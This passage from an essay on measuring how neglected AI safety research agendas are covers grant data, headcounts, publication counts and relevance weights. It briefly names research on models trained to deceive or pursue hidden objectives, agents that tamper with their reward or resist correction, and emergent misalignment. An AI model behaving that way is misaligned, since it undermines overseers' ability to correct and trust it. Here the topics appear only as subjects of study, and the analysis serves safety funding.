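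Donors' advisers create a similar problem, because the donor and the adviser could both report the same grant. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* counts over $200 million that the organization directed from donors other than Good Ventures, its main funder. Manifund expects overlaps not to change the overall picture substantially, which is reasonable for a total near $2 billion. But one repeated grant can make an agenda that runs on $1 million appear to have twice as much.

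Much of the money isn't tied to a particular agenda. Kairos, which supports university groups and other ways into AI safety, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years of field-building, and the people it helps train may work on any agenda. The research organisation FAR.AI announced more than $30 million from several funders for both research and field-building (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). An analyst can split such grants by how staff spend their time, if the organisation shares that information, or put them in a separate category. Dividing them equally among agendas would make every small agenda look better funded than it is.

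Mergers can make it hard to tell how much money a research area receives. Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training, started with $143,000 in 2023, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). It later merged with Resolution, a new alignment organisation with a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Crediting the whole grant to Timaeus's original agenda would make a small research area look like one of the best funded in the field, but nobody outside Resolution knows what smaller share would be right.

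The databases are also incomplete and keep changing. When Manifund checked, Coefficient Giving's public database was still missing the Redwood grant and the Resolution grant, its largest for AI safety. The 2025 total for one of its funds fell from $97 million to $85 million within two weeks, apparently because staff had re-dated or reclassified grants. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund can itemise only 9 per cent of an estimated $47 million.

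### An agenda with little money and many researchers

The 2024 survey gives both funding and FTEs for a few agendas, and the two measures can diverge widely. For example, EleutherAI, an open research group, had 6 FTEs building interpretability tools and $2.64 million in announced funding for 2023 and 2024. Andrew Saxe's group, which uses simplified models to study how neural networks learn, had 10 to 50 FTEs and "over £25,000" (about $33,000) in funding.

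Saxe's agenda receives about one-eightieth as much money as EleutherAI's. If the two are equally important and tractable, extra effort on Saxe's would therefore seem about eighty times as valuable under the 1/n rule. But Saxe's agenda has 1.7 to 8 times as many researchers, and by that measure an extra researcher there would be worth only 12 to 60 per cent as much as one added to EleutherAI's.

The headcount is much closer to the truth here, because £25,000 can't support ten people for two years. Fellowships and academic funders outside AI safety also support the group, and universities usually pay some salaries. EleutherAI's funding comes to $220,000 per FTE per year, which could plausibly be the full cost. The headcount is too high, though, since only part of the Saxe group's work concerns safety. If only a tenth does, the agenda would have 1 to 5 FTEs and would be the smaller of the two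 after all, but by a factor of six at most.

Dollars are still a legitimate unit for the 1/n rule if the count includes all of them. Suppose each researcher costs c dollars a year, so that n researchers cost S = nc. One more dollar buys 1/c of a researcher, and its marginal value is

> (Bk/n) × (1/c) = Bk/S

A funder can therefore use total spending in place of n, provided a new researcher costs about as much as the existing ones. Suppose the Saxe group has 20 people working on safety at $70,000 each, for a total of $1.4 million a year, against $1.3 million for EleutherAI. The Saxe group would have three times as many people, but a dollar would also buy three times as much of a researcher's time there. A dollar would then do about the same good in either agenda, and the eightyfold gap came from leaving out most of S.

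Leaving out work done inside companies leads to the same mistake on a larger scale. At McAleese's rates, the 500 or more full-time-equivalent staff that Arb Research counts in iterative alignment would cost at least $200 million to $300 million a year. Almost none of that would appear in a grant database, so someone who looked only at grants could easily conclude that the agenda had no funding.

### Short of money or short of people

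An extra dollar adds research only if someone can use it well. To find out whether money or talent is scarcer, McAleese suggests asking whether the field would gain more from one additional talented researcher or from that researcher's salary, say $100,000. If good candidates are waiting for jobs, the salary is worth more because it can quickly fund one of them. If there are few candidates, the researcher is worth more because the money might go unspent. The answer depends on how good a researcher has to be to count as talented, and it can differ between agendas.

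Rejected proposals are more informative than the number of applications. A funding round called grantmaking.ai had $1 million to give and received 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, and the round funded 33. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore got nothing from it, which is fairly good evidence of a funding shortage.

The Alignment Project's figures are harder to interpret. It received more than 800 applications, which UK AISI cut to 101 on grounds such as relevance, feasibility and the team's ability. It funded 60, about 7 per cent of all applications but 59 per cent of the shortlist, and the first rate suggests that money was much tighter than the second does. To judge how tight it was, a funder would need to know how many of the other 41 UK AISI would have supported with a larger budget.

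Applicants can far outnumber places even when the main shortage is of experienced people. The research training programme SERI MATS had 460 applicants for its summer 2023 round and accepted about 60, at a cost of less than $1 million. McAleese thought that neither applicants nor money could have been the main limit, and suspected a shortage of mentors and of people able to run such a programme.

Coefficient Giving now says it has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff time is the main limit on its growth. An agenda can therefore be short of money even when its largest potential funder has plenty, because no grantmaker has had time to assess it. This is a different problem from a lack of researchers, and hiring another grantmaker might solve it.

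Spending can grow much faster than research when researchers are scarce. Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to budget for more computing and higher salaries. More computing increases the work done on an agenda, but a higher salary may only move a researcher from one organisation to another. Coefficient Giving's 2026 budget is about three times its 2025 budget, but this does not mean that three times as much research is under way.

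Money can also bring in new people, though usually more slowly, by paying for training or for academics in other fields to try an alignment problem. The Alignment Project funded such academics, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* favours areas that the institute thinks the AI safety community "currently underrates". A funder who suspects that a small agenda lacks money can test this with an open call for proposals. If the funder offers ten grants and gets thirty strong proposals, the agenda was short of money. If only two proposals are worth funding, the agenda needs mentors and trained researchers before it can use a larger budget.

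## Counting publications

Papers are easier to trace than salaries or grants, because most are public and list a date, the authors' names and usually their employers. A bibliometric study is a statistical study of such records. Researchers choose a corpus (the publications they will search), pick out the papers about AI safety, and assign each one to a topic. They then count papers, authors or citations, and measure how fast the numbers grow. Every step misses some relevant papers and includes some irrelevant ones, and a few such errors can determine whether a small topic looks empty.

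### Finding the papers

The simplest way to find safety papers is to search for keywords. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They got 2,666 papers this way and found 117 more by following citations from 11 influential ones. They screened the papers by hand and rejected any that weren't mainly about AI, weren't clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or applied only to one narrow domain. They kept 383, so about six in seven of the papers they found were irrelevant.

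Keyword searches return irrelevant papers and miss relevant ones. When Arb Research searched for "alignment", it had to remove papers on sequence indexing from the results. Some academics say "steerability" where others say "alignment", as *Methodology* notes, so a search for one word misses papers that use only the other.

Citations can help find papers that use unfamiliar vocabulary. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) used a map of scientific literature built at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The map groups papers into clusters by how they cite one another. Toner and Acharya looked for research on robustness (making systems work reliably in unusual or hostile conditions), interpretability, and reward learning (having a system learn what its goal should be).

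Toner and Acharya began with clusters in which at least 5 per cent of papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. There were 42, including one about spelling correction, probably because "error correction" was a keyword. They read the titles of 20 to 30 papers in each cluster and cut the list to 13. They then read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each, and dropped any cluster where under 40 per cent of the papers seemed relevant. Eight clusters remained, with 15,197 papers.

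Another CSET project, the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), trained a classifier to recognise safety papers. As ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains, staff first labelled a set of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple rules, such as whether an article contains a certain keyword, and kept those that were right at least 74 per cent of the time when they flagged an article as safety research. It used these rules together to give rough labels to a much larger set of articles, and trained the classifier on those. ETO then ran the classifier on every English-language AI article in a database that, according to its *Documentation*, holds over 280 million scholarly articles on all subjects.

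A large language model can now do the reading instead. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 study, used DeepSeek V4 Flash to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted at three major machine learning conferences since 2019. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety and assigned each of those to one of 17 topics.

### Precision and recall

Two numbers describe how well any of these searches works. Precision is the share of flagged papers that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant papers that the search flags. Anyone who knows both can correct the count:

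> true count = flagged papers × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a search returns 500 papers. If its precision is 0.8, 400 of them are relevant. If its recall is 0.4, those 400 are 40 per cent of all the relevant papers, so the true count is 400 ÷ 0.4 = 1,000, twice the number the search returned.

This kind of error can change the ranking of topics because recall differs between them. If the error were uniform, every count would be too low by the same factor and the ranking would stay the same. If a search also flags 500 papers on a second topic, with the same precision of 0.8 but a recall of 0.8, the true count there is 500, half as many as on the first topic, even though the two look equally crowded. Recall is probably highest for topics with a settled vocabulary and lowest for new ones that researchers haven't agreed on a name for, so keyword searches will tend to make new topics look more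 neglected than they are.

Improving precision often worsens recall, and vice versa. Toner and Acharya kept two interpretability clusters, with 5,004 papers between them. They estimated that about 4,200 of these were relevant, a precision of 0.84. They discarded five other clusters with 2,775 papers, of which about 530 were relevant. Keeping all seven clusters would have included those 530 papers but cut precision to 0.61. Recall would still have been below 1, because some interpretability papers are surely in clusters that never reached the shortlist.

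Their estimates of relevance are also rough, with a stated margin of ten percentage points either way. For one reward learning cluster of 1,352 papers, the relevant share is 81 per cent in the main text of their brief and 56 per cent in the appendix, a difference of about 340 papers.

Precision is fairly easy to estimate by reading a sample of the flagged papers and counting how many are relevant. Recall is harder to estimate because it requires finding relevant papers among those the search did not flag, where they are rare. If one unflagged paper in 200 is relevant, a person who reads a thousand of them will find about five, which is too few for a reliable estimate. The corrected count is also sensitive to recall. In the example above, it is 800 papers if recall is 0.5 and about 1,330 if recall is 0.3.

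The 74 per cent in ETO's account is a minimum for the individual rules and doesn't measure the finished classifier, which may be better or worse. ETO warns that the classifier sometimes produces false positives and asks readers to treat its numbers as estimates.

### Totals and growth

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared five AI companies with six universities, using a corpus of 9,439 papers on generative AI. Studies with different corpora disagree widely about safety's share of AI research:

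| Study | Corpus | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | clusters in which most papers are about AI | 15,197 | under 1% |
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Strauss and colleagues | generative AI papers, January 2020–March 2025 | 1,178, including reliability | 12.5% |

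Most of this variation comes from the corpus. ETO has a very broad definition of safety, which covers unwanted bias, explainability and robustness to noisy data. The conference study puts fairness, explainability and truthfulness in separate classes, and still finds twice the share of safety papers. ETO measures safety research as a share of all AI research in English, including a great deal of applied work. About a tenth of this research has a medical application, according to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. The conferences mostly publish research on machine learning methods, where safety papers are more common.

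Growth rates vary even more. ETO found that safety research roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023 (a rise of 312 per cent), but its share of AI research remained small because the whole field was growing. In the conference study, safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, with one of the three conferences still to come that year. Their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent.

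The definitions also explain much of this gap. Research on robustness and explainability was well established in 2018, so ETO's count started from a large base. The conference study covered work on advanced AI and misalignment, of which there was very little in 2019, so almost any increase would be large in percentage terms. A funder who wants to know whether a topic is becoming crowded should look at how many papers it gained as well as the percentage. A topic that goes from one paper to ten has grown by 900 per cent but may still have only a handful of people working on it.

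### Topics with almost no papers

Funders looking for neglected problems care less about the total number of papers than about which topics have few or none. To find topics with no papers, a study has to start from a list of topics drawn up in advance, because clustering existing papers only reveals topics that already have papers.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, started from such a list, with 11 topics drawn from existing research agendas and conversations with experts. They work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, and wanted to know which topics funders could leave to AI companies. They collected safety papers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published between January 2022 and July 2024. A paper qualified if it was on a company's website or its first author listed the company as an affiliation.

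Of the 80 papers they found, 31 were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. The remaining 11 covered five other topics. Only one paper was about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to deceive or misbehave in order to study that behavior. None was about multi-agent safety (risks from AI systems interacting with one another) or AI control.

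The conference study has similar topics, though its authors drew the boundaries in their own way:

| Topic | Company papers, 2022–July 2024 | Conference papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 19 | 657 |
| Robustness | 10 | 298 |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 45 |
| AI control | 0 | 9 |
| Model organisms | 1 | 5 |

Both studies found almost no publications on control or model organisms, which is better evidence of neglect than either study alone. Their results differ on multi-agent safety, perhaps because universities do more of it. DeepMind has also published on how AI systems interact in general, but Delaney and colleagues did not count that work as safety research.

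Several things can make a topic look less studied than it is. One is that both studies gave each paper a single topic, so a paper that fits two counts towards only one. For instance, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and then asked other teams to uncover it. Arb Research lists the paper under pragmatic interpretability, though it also fits under model organisms. Many model organisms are built to test some other technique, so the counts probably miss a good part of the research on them.

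Counts also depend on which publications are included. The conference study has nine control papers from eight years, while Arb Research lists 22 outputs on control from a single year. Arb Research includes preprints and blog posts, which the conference study leaves out. The conference study acknowledges that a large part of safety research appears in such places, and recommends reading its numbers as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream machine learning.

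Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's results have the same weakness. They sorted their 383 papers into eight types of risk. The most common was "noise and outliers", such as a classifier that fails on mislabelled data. The least common was "undesirable behavior", which includes agents that tamper with their own reward or resist correction. Researchers discuss this last type heavily on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which the review did not cover, so its low count is weak evidence of neglect. The review also stopped at November 2023. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had set out to show how broad safety research is, and their corpus is much better suited to that than to finding gaps.

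With counts this low, classification errors can outnumber the real papers. If the language model in the conference study wrongly labelled 1 per cent of the 657 interpretability papers as model organisms, it would add six or seven papers to a topic that has five. A count of zero can also arise by chance. If one in 40 company safety projects was about control, and each project was equally likely to lead to a paper, there would still be a 13 per cent chance of finding no control papers among 80.

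Delaney and colleagues also missed papers, because an error in their code wrongly excluded some from the first version of their study, which counted 61. The web page for IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* still gives that number. If all 61 belong to the corrected set, the first search had a recall of at most 0.76. Missing a quarter of the papers would hardly change how much research human feedback appears to get, but it could easily make a topic with one paper appear to have none.

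Paper counts can also reveal uneven effort within a well-funded area. Of the 6,154 papers in Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters, 4,406 were in a cluster almost entirely about adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. In a classic example, changes too small for a person to see make a classifier label a photograph of a dog as an ostrich. Toner and Acharya suggested that the prestige of this topic may have led researchers to neglect related problems. The count can't test this hypothesis because it doesn't show how much work those other problems need.

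### Authors and citations

Counting authors can find people whom headcounts based on safety organisations' staff pages would miss. The conference study checked the text of about 2,300 safety papers against a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found a link in only about 600. The share with a link fell from five of nine papers in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026. These figures are lower bounds, since the study estimates that it missed about a tenth of affiliations, but most of the papers clearly come from people outside the organisations it tracked.

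Counts for a single organisation depend heavily on how a study assigns credit. Google DeepMind is credited with 107 of the conference papers if one author is enough, and with 42 if its researchers must have led the work. Delaney and colleagues looked mainly at first authors, so they would have missed many papers that company researchers helped to write.

ETO's *AI safety* page counts 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with an author at an American organisation, and 6,772 with an author at a Chinese one. American output grew by 66 per cent over the period and Chinese output by 365 per cent. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so the Chinese total is probably too low. A funder who asks only American colleagues whether anyone is working on a problem may therefore get an out-of-date answer.

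Citations are a poor measure of neglect because they reflect readers' interest in a paper and are weak evidence of how much effort went into it. In ETO's data for 2018 to 2023, safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall, which suggests that other researchers read safety work. Good papers on a small topic can also have few citations because there are few researchers to cite each other.

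### Arb Research's list of outputs

For its annual review, Arb Research collected papers and blog posts from December 2024 to November 2025. It took every arXiv preprint with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and everything by about 120 safety researchers. It added all posts on the Alignment Forum, LessWrong posts about AI, and links from reading lists kept by several people. The collection contained more than 3,000 links.

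A language model then removed links that looked irrelevant and suggested an agenda for each of the others. It systematically left out some kinds of work, so the reviewers went back through a loosely filtered list and reclassified the papers by hand. They also tried automated clustering and having AI revise their list of agendas to fit the papers, but neither worked well. Human judgment therefore determined both the categories in the final review and which papers belong in each.

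The review has about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Arb Research attributes the increase to growth in the field and a harder search by the reviewers. It estimates that the field grows by around 20 per cent a year, which would have raised 300 links to only 360. Even if the number of papers grows faster than the number of people in the field, most of the increase probably reflects the harder search. A harder search could also explain why any particular agenda's list became longer between editions.

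Some errors survived the manual check. One entry covers "Neglected Approaches", AE Studio's search for overlooked alignment ideas. AE Studio pointed out that all three outputs in the entry had invented titles, although the links led to its real work. The entry also cited a critique that did not exist, with an obvious placeholder as its web address. AE Studio suspected that a language model had made up the titles, and didn't know how many other entries had the same fault. A count of this entry's outputs would still have been correct, but anyone who classified them by title would have relied on false information.

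### Papers per researcher

Using papers to measure effort assumes that a year of work produces about the same number of papers in every agenda. Arb Research's review allows a rough check because many entries include both a list of outputs and an estimate of FTEs, but the review does not explain how Arb made those estimates.

| Agenda | Listed outputs | Estimated FTEs | Outputs per FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
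| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 | 30–60 | 0.05–0.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 17 | 10–50 | 0.34–1.7 |
| Unlearning | 18 | 10–50 | 0.36–1.8 |
| Iterative alignment | 18 | over 500 | under 0.04 |

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave much more widely. Research on it has produced nearly six times as many papers as pragmatic interpretability, which makes pragmatic interpretability look more neglected. But pragmatic interpretability has between 0.6 and 6 times as many researchers as emergent misalignment, so it is more likely to be the larger of the two. Each full-time-equivalent researcher in emergent misalignment produced between 3.4 and 34 times as many listed outputs as one in pragmatic interpretability.

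Part of this difference comes from how people divide their work into papers. The three outputs that Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists for pragmatic interpretability have 47 different authors, 35 of them on a single paper. The author count falls within the estimated range of 30 to 60 FTEs, although few of the 47 can have spent the whole year on the agenda. The agenda also shares tools with some neighbouring agendas, so related papers may appear elsewhere in the review. Arb Research describes its lists as "some outputs" and cautions that a paper's absence is not strong evidence against it.

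Some problems are also easier to write papers about than others. Someone studying emergent misalignment can train a model on a new kind of bad data, measure what happens and write up the result. A researcher working on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model, can propose a method and test whether the knowledge comes back. But someone trying to work out what it would mean for an agent to accept correction may spend a year discarding definitions and have nothing to publish. Arb Research admits that it tries to include work at this early stage but mostly ends up with "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which people can already write papers.

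ETO's definition excludes research agendas, and its guidelines make an article less likely to count if it mainly reframes a problem or defines questions for later research. This keeps vague papers out of the data, but it also removes much of what people produce when a field is new. Several researchers could therefore work full-time on a new theoretical agenda while ETO counts almost none of their output.

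Publication counts are more useful for tracking one agenda over time than for comparing agendas, as long as the search method and the researchers' publishing habits stay about the same. If papers on unlearning double in two years under those conditions, the effort on it has probably grown a lot. Finding twice as many papers on unlearning as on agent foundations would be very weak evidence that unlearning gets more effort.

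### Work that companies don't publish

In the table, iterative alignment has as many outputs as unlearning but at least ten times as many staff. Most of this work happens inside AI companies, where much of what researchers learn goes into products instead of papers, so judging the agenda by its outputs would miss most of the effort.

Delaney and colleagues list several reasons why a company might not publish its safety research. The results may also make models more capable, which would help competitors or foreign governments. Some researchers may not want the trouble of writing a paper. Companies also have more reason to withhold some topics than others. Publishing interpretability research is relatively harmless, while a paper on defending a model against attack could teach attackers how to get past the defence. Delaney and colleagues' totals of 19 interpretability papers and 10 robustness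 papers may therefore partly reflect what the companies were willing to release.

Companies also publish safety research outside papers. Arb Research notes that much of OpenAI's public safety work now appears in its system cards, the roughly 60-page documents that accompany new models. Delaney and colleagues counted only papers, so they would have missed this work.

To allow for unpublished work, Delaney and colleagues also asked what incentives companies have to pursue each topic. A company might expect some research to improve its reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. For example, training models on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots more helpful, so companies have a commercial reason to keep using it. The three topics with few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives were model organisms, multi-agent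 safety and safety by design. Safety by design aims to build systems that are safe from the start, for instance with formal proofs about their behaviour. AI control also had no papers, but Delaney and colleagues did not include it among the three.

This approach is at least an attempt to estimate what the companies will do, which a funder needs to know. But it relies on judgment, and Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out the values of the companies' leaders and staff, which might lead the companies to do more safety research than their incentives alone would suggest. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, another attempt to measure safety's share of company publications, opens by warning that its measurement is accurate but only doubtfully connected to what its author wanted to know. A funder who finds no company papers on a topic should ask people at the companies whether anyone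 is working on it.

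## Whether research without a safety label should be counted

An engineer who keeps a self-driving car's vision system working in snow is doing robustness research, even if she has never thought about AI alignment. A count based on safety organisations' staff pages leaves her out, while a broad search for papers may count her in full. Research is labelled if its authors describe it as AI safety or alignment, and unlabelled if it may help with the same problems but they describe it as something else. A funder can exclude unlabelled research, count all of it that is technically relevant, or count a fraction of each unit (the relevance weight) as effort on the alignment problem.

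Counting research without a safety label can reverse a ranking of neglected areas. Suppose area A has 20 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled FTEs, and area B has 60 labelled and 100 unlabelled. If unlabelled work gets a relevance weight of w, the effort on A is 20 + 2,000w and the effort on B is 60 + 100w.

| Relevance weight | Effort on A | Effort on B | More neglected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 | A |
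| 1% | 40 | 61 | A |
| 2.1% | 62 | 62 | tie |
| 5% | 120 | 65 | B |
| 20% | 420 | 80 | B |
| 100% | 2,020 | 160 | B |

The two areas are equally neglected when 1,900w = 40, or when w is about 2.1 per cent. At that weight, about 48 unlabelled researchers do as much for the problem as one labelled researcher. A is more neglected if the funder thinks it would take more than that, say 100, and B is more neglected if the funder thinks it would take fewer, say 20.

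The unlabelled work in the two areas can also have different weights. A then has more effort than B when A's weight is above 2 per cent plus a twentieth of B's weight. This threshold is 2 per cent if B's unlabelled work counts for nothing and 7 per cent if it counts in full. Because B's weight changes the threshold so little, a funder with limited time should study the unlabelled work in A and not worry much about B's.

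### The case for each way of counting

When 80,000 Hours scores neglectedness, it usually counts only direct effort, meaning work by groups that are consciously trying to solve the problem. Indirect effort is hard to measure, and its usefulness is even harder to judge. The organisation argues that leaving indirect effort out does no harm, because it affects the tractability score instead. If people with other goals have already tried most of the promising approaches, doubling the direct effort will solve less of what remains.

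The logarithmic model shows how this works. Suppose an area has L labelled and U unlabelled FTEs, and that progress is k ln(L + wU). One more labelled researcher then adds k/(L + wU), which can be split into

> (1/L) × kL/(L + wU)

The first factor is neglectedness, measured by labelled work alone. The second is tractability, the progress that comes from a proportional increase in labelled work. Multiplying them cancels L, so the answer is the same as if the funder had used weighted effort from the start. 80,000 Hours also expects a weighted count to give roughly the same result, provided the funder uses it for both factors.

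The funder still needs to know w. At a weight of 10 per cent, tractability is 9 per cent of k in area A and 86 per cent in area B. An extra researcher would then do about three times as much good in B as in A, but a funder who counts only labelled researchers and assumes that the areas are equally tractable will conclude that the researcher would do three times as much good in A.

The case for counting research without a safety label is that a method works just as well if its inventor had some other purpose. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about ageing. Few institutes study how to prevent it, but biomedical researchers answer related questions and develop methods that also apply to ageing, and they are probably responsible for most of the progress.

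Counting all research at full weight assumes that the average unlabelled researcher in an area does as much for alignment as the average labelled one, which is hard to believe when the 2,000 unlabelled researchers have other goals. A more careful method would count only the relevant unlabelled papers, but if the funder reads them all and keeps one in fifty, the result is much the same as giving every unlabelled paper a weight of 2 per cent. Both methods therefore depend on a relevance weight, and the funder may as well estimate it openly.

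### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) is the best-known attempt to estimate how much unlabelled research contributes to AI safety. Published estimates had put the number of people working on the problem at under 100, which Leech thought was too low because it left out academics in neighbouring fields. He based his argument on what he called the mid-term safety hypothesis, the weak form of which is that at least some work on current systems will transfer to aligning much more advanced ones.

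He started with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, and then estimated four proportions:

- C, the share of AI work that is on capabilities
- S, the share that is on short-term safety
- CS, the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety
- SL, the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety

The relevant share of academic AI research is then

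> (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

The first term covers capabilities work that also helps with short-term and then long-term safety, and the second covers work that was about safety from the start. Leech multiplied this share by the size of the field, then gave the remaining work a relevance weight of 20 per cent, assuming that a unit of it was 80 per cent less effective than a unit of research aimed directly at advanced AI.

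Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of the work is on capabilities and 5 per cent on short-term safety, and that both overlaps are 10 per cent. The relevant share is then 1.3 per cent, which in a field of 90,000 people is 1,170 FTEs, or 234 after the discount. Halving both overlaps reduces the discounted figure to 81, and doubling both raises it to 756. Nobody knows either overlap to within a factor of two, so this ninefold range is, if anything, too narrow.

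For comparison, Leech cited a review of 2019's safety research that covered about 110 researchers. He concluded that academics in adjacent areas contributed at least on the same order as the labelled community. He was highly confident that their contribution was notable but had little confidence in the particular numbers.

Several of his choices lowered the estimate. He left out industry and every academic field except computer science. To avoid double counting, he also counted labelled research done at universities, perhaps a third of all labelled research, only on the labelled side. Even so, he did not think the result changed the priority of AI safety as a cause, because the field was still tiny compared with investment in AI capabilities.

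Most of the objections in the comments were about the discount. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, thought that alignment probably needs focused attention and that people trying to do other things rarely help with its core problems. He guessed that the labelled community did about 70 per cent of the work, weighted by value. If 110 labelled researchers did 70 per cent, everyone else did the equivalent of 47. Dividing 47 by the 1,170 FTEs in the invented example gives a weight of 4 per cent, one-fifth of the weight Leech used.

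Shlegeris also pointed out that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, including inverse reinforcement learning (working out an agent's goals from its behaviour) and adversarial training, but had then named two pieces of safety-labelled work from 2019 alone that seemed more significant. Leech replied that the nine were only the ones he happened to know of.

Another commenter asked how much less useful research becomes when the researcher doesn't know that AI might pose an existential risk. He could imagine a loss of only 10 per cent, but would not have been too surprised by 98 per cent. In the example, a loss of 10 per cent makes area A far more crowded than area B. A loss of 98 per cent leaves A with 60 effective FTEs and B with 62, so A is still very slightly more neglected.

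Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours agreed with Leech's central point but noted that most problems benefit from neighbouring research. If unlabelled researchers do 30 per cent of the useful work on every problem, every total rises by the same proportion and the ranking stays the same. This is a reasonable defence of comparing AI safety with other causes, but a much weaker one for comparing alignment agendas, because some agendas border huge commercial and academic fields and others have almost no neighbouring research.

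One commenter worried instead about adding up effort across problems that all need solving. Two methods of supervising AI systems may be substitutes, in which case it matters little if one is neglected. But if safe AI requires both robustness and alignment, thousands of robustness researchers can't make up for a lack of work on alignment. A weight should therefore apply to a specific problem. In interpretability, for example, a commenter who worked on medical AI thought that over 90 per cent of research on explaining AI decisions had very little value for understanding how models work internally, and that tools for doing so were still very neglected.

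Leech later reviewed the discussion and thought the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound. That seems right. His model is good evidence that the weight is above zero, but for areas A and B the funder needs to know whether the weight is above or below 2 per cent, and the model is far too uncertain to show that.

### What companies will pay for anyway

Critch thought that two areas popular with safety researchers were not neglected, because companies have strong commercial reasons to fund them. The first is robustness to unfamiliar conditions. A company can't sell an AI product that fails whenever its surroundings change, so he expected the industry to keep working on this. The commenter on medical AI, for example, said that when his team was putting AI models into hospital radiology clinics, it had to build more models to detect unusual images and check that each scan showed the right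 body part. The second is preference learning, in which a system learns what people want. Advertisers have always needed this, and Critch expected them to keep funding it.

Critch's argument is mainly that commercial research will continue and grow whether or not a charitable funder joins in. A high relevance weight means something different, which is that the existing commercial work helps with alignment. His argument still requires a weight above zero, because commercial research can fill a gap in alignment only if some of it helps.

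A funder should therefore ask whether a commercial field's work helps with the alignment problem and whether companies will pay for it anyway. If both answers are yes, extra money will add little. If the work helps but companies are likely to stop paying for it, today's headcount overstates future effort. If the work doesn't help, the problem can be neglected however large the field is. For example, companies have a strong incentive to train a chatbot to give answers that its users like. They have less reason to train it to tell the truth when users can't judge the answer, and this second problem may be neglected even if thousands of people work on the first.

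The researcher Ben Garfinkel, whom Leech quotes in the comments, gives a more hopeful example. A cleaning robot trained only to minimise dust may throw away dusty valuables or tear open cushions. No company can sell such a robot until somebody finds a better way to give it goals, so companies have to fund some alignment research. Leech accepts the reasoning but worries that the methods companies develop for weak systems may be weak too. If so, commercial incentives would produce a lot of work that would get a low weight.

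Critch also questioned whether progress in these areas helps at all, because he thought better robustness and preference learning would mostly let companies release AI products sooner, leaving governments less time to agree on treaties. A funder who accepts this should rate the area as less important and leave its relevance weight unchanged. Setting the weight to zero because the work might do harm would reduce the recorded effort, making the area look more neglected and so more attractive to fund, contrary to Critch's conclusion.

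### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

Some safety properties may improve simply because models become more capable. If so, capabilities researchers are already working on them, whatever label they use. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety properties improve with capability, using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models.

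They first gave each model a capabilities score, which was a weighted combination of its results on 12 benchmarks of general knowledge and reasoning. To choose the weights, they put the results on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the combination that varied most between models. For the 26 chat models in the main analysis, this combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in results. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capabilities ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model.

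| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | reading long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
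| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity part | lacking knowledge useful for attacks | −0.86 |

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. The capabilities benchmarks, by comparison, had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. They said a company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. They advised safety researchers to concentrate on problems that will persist as models grow.

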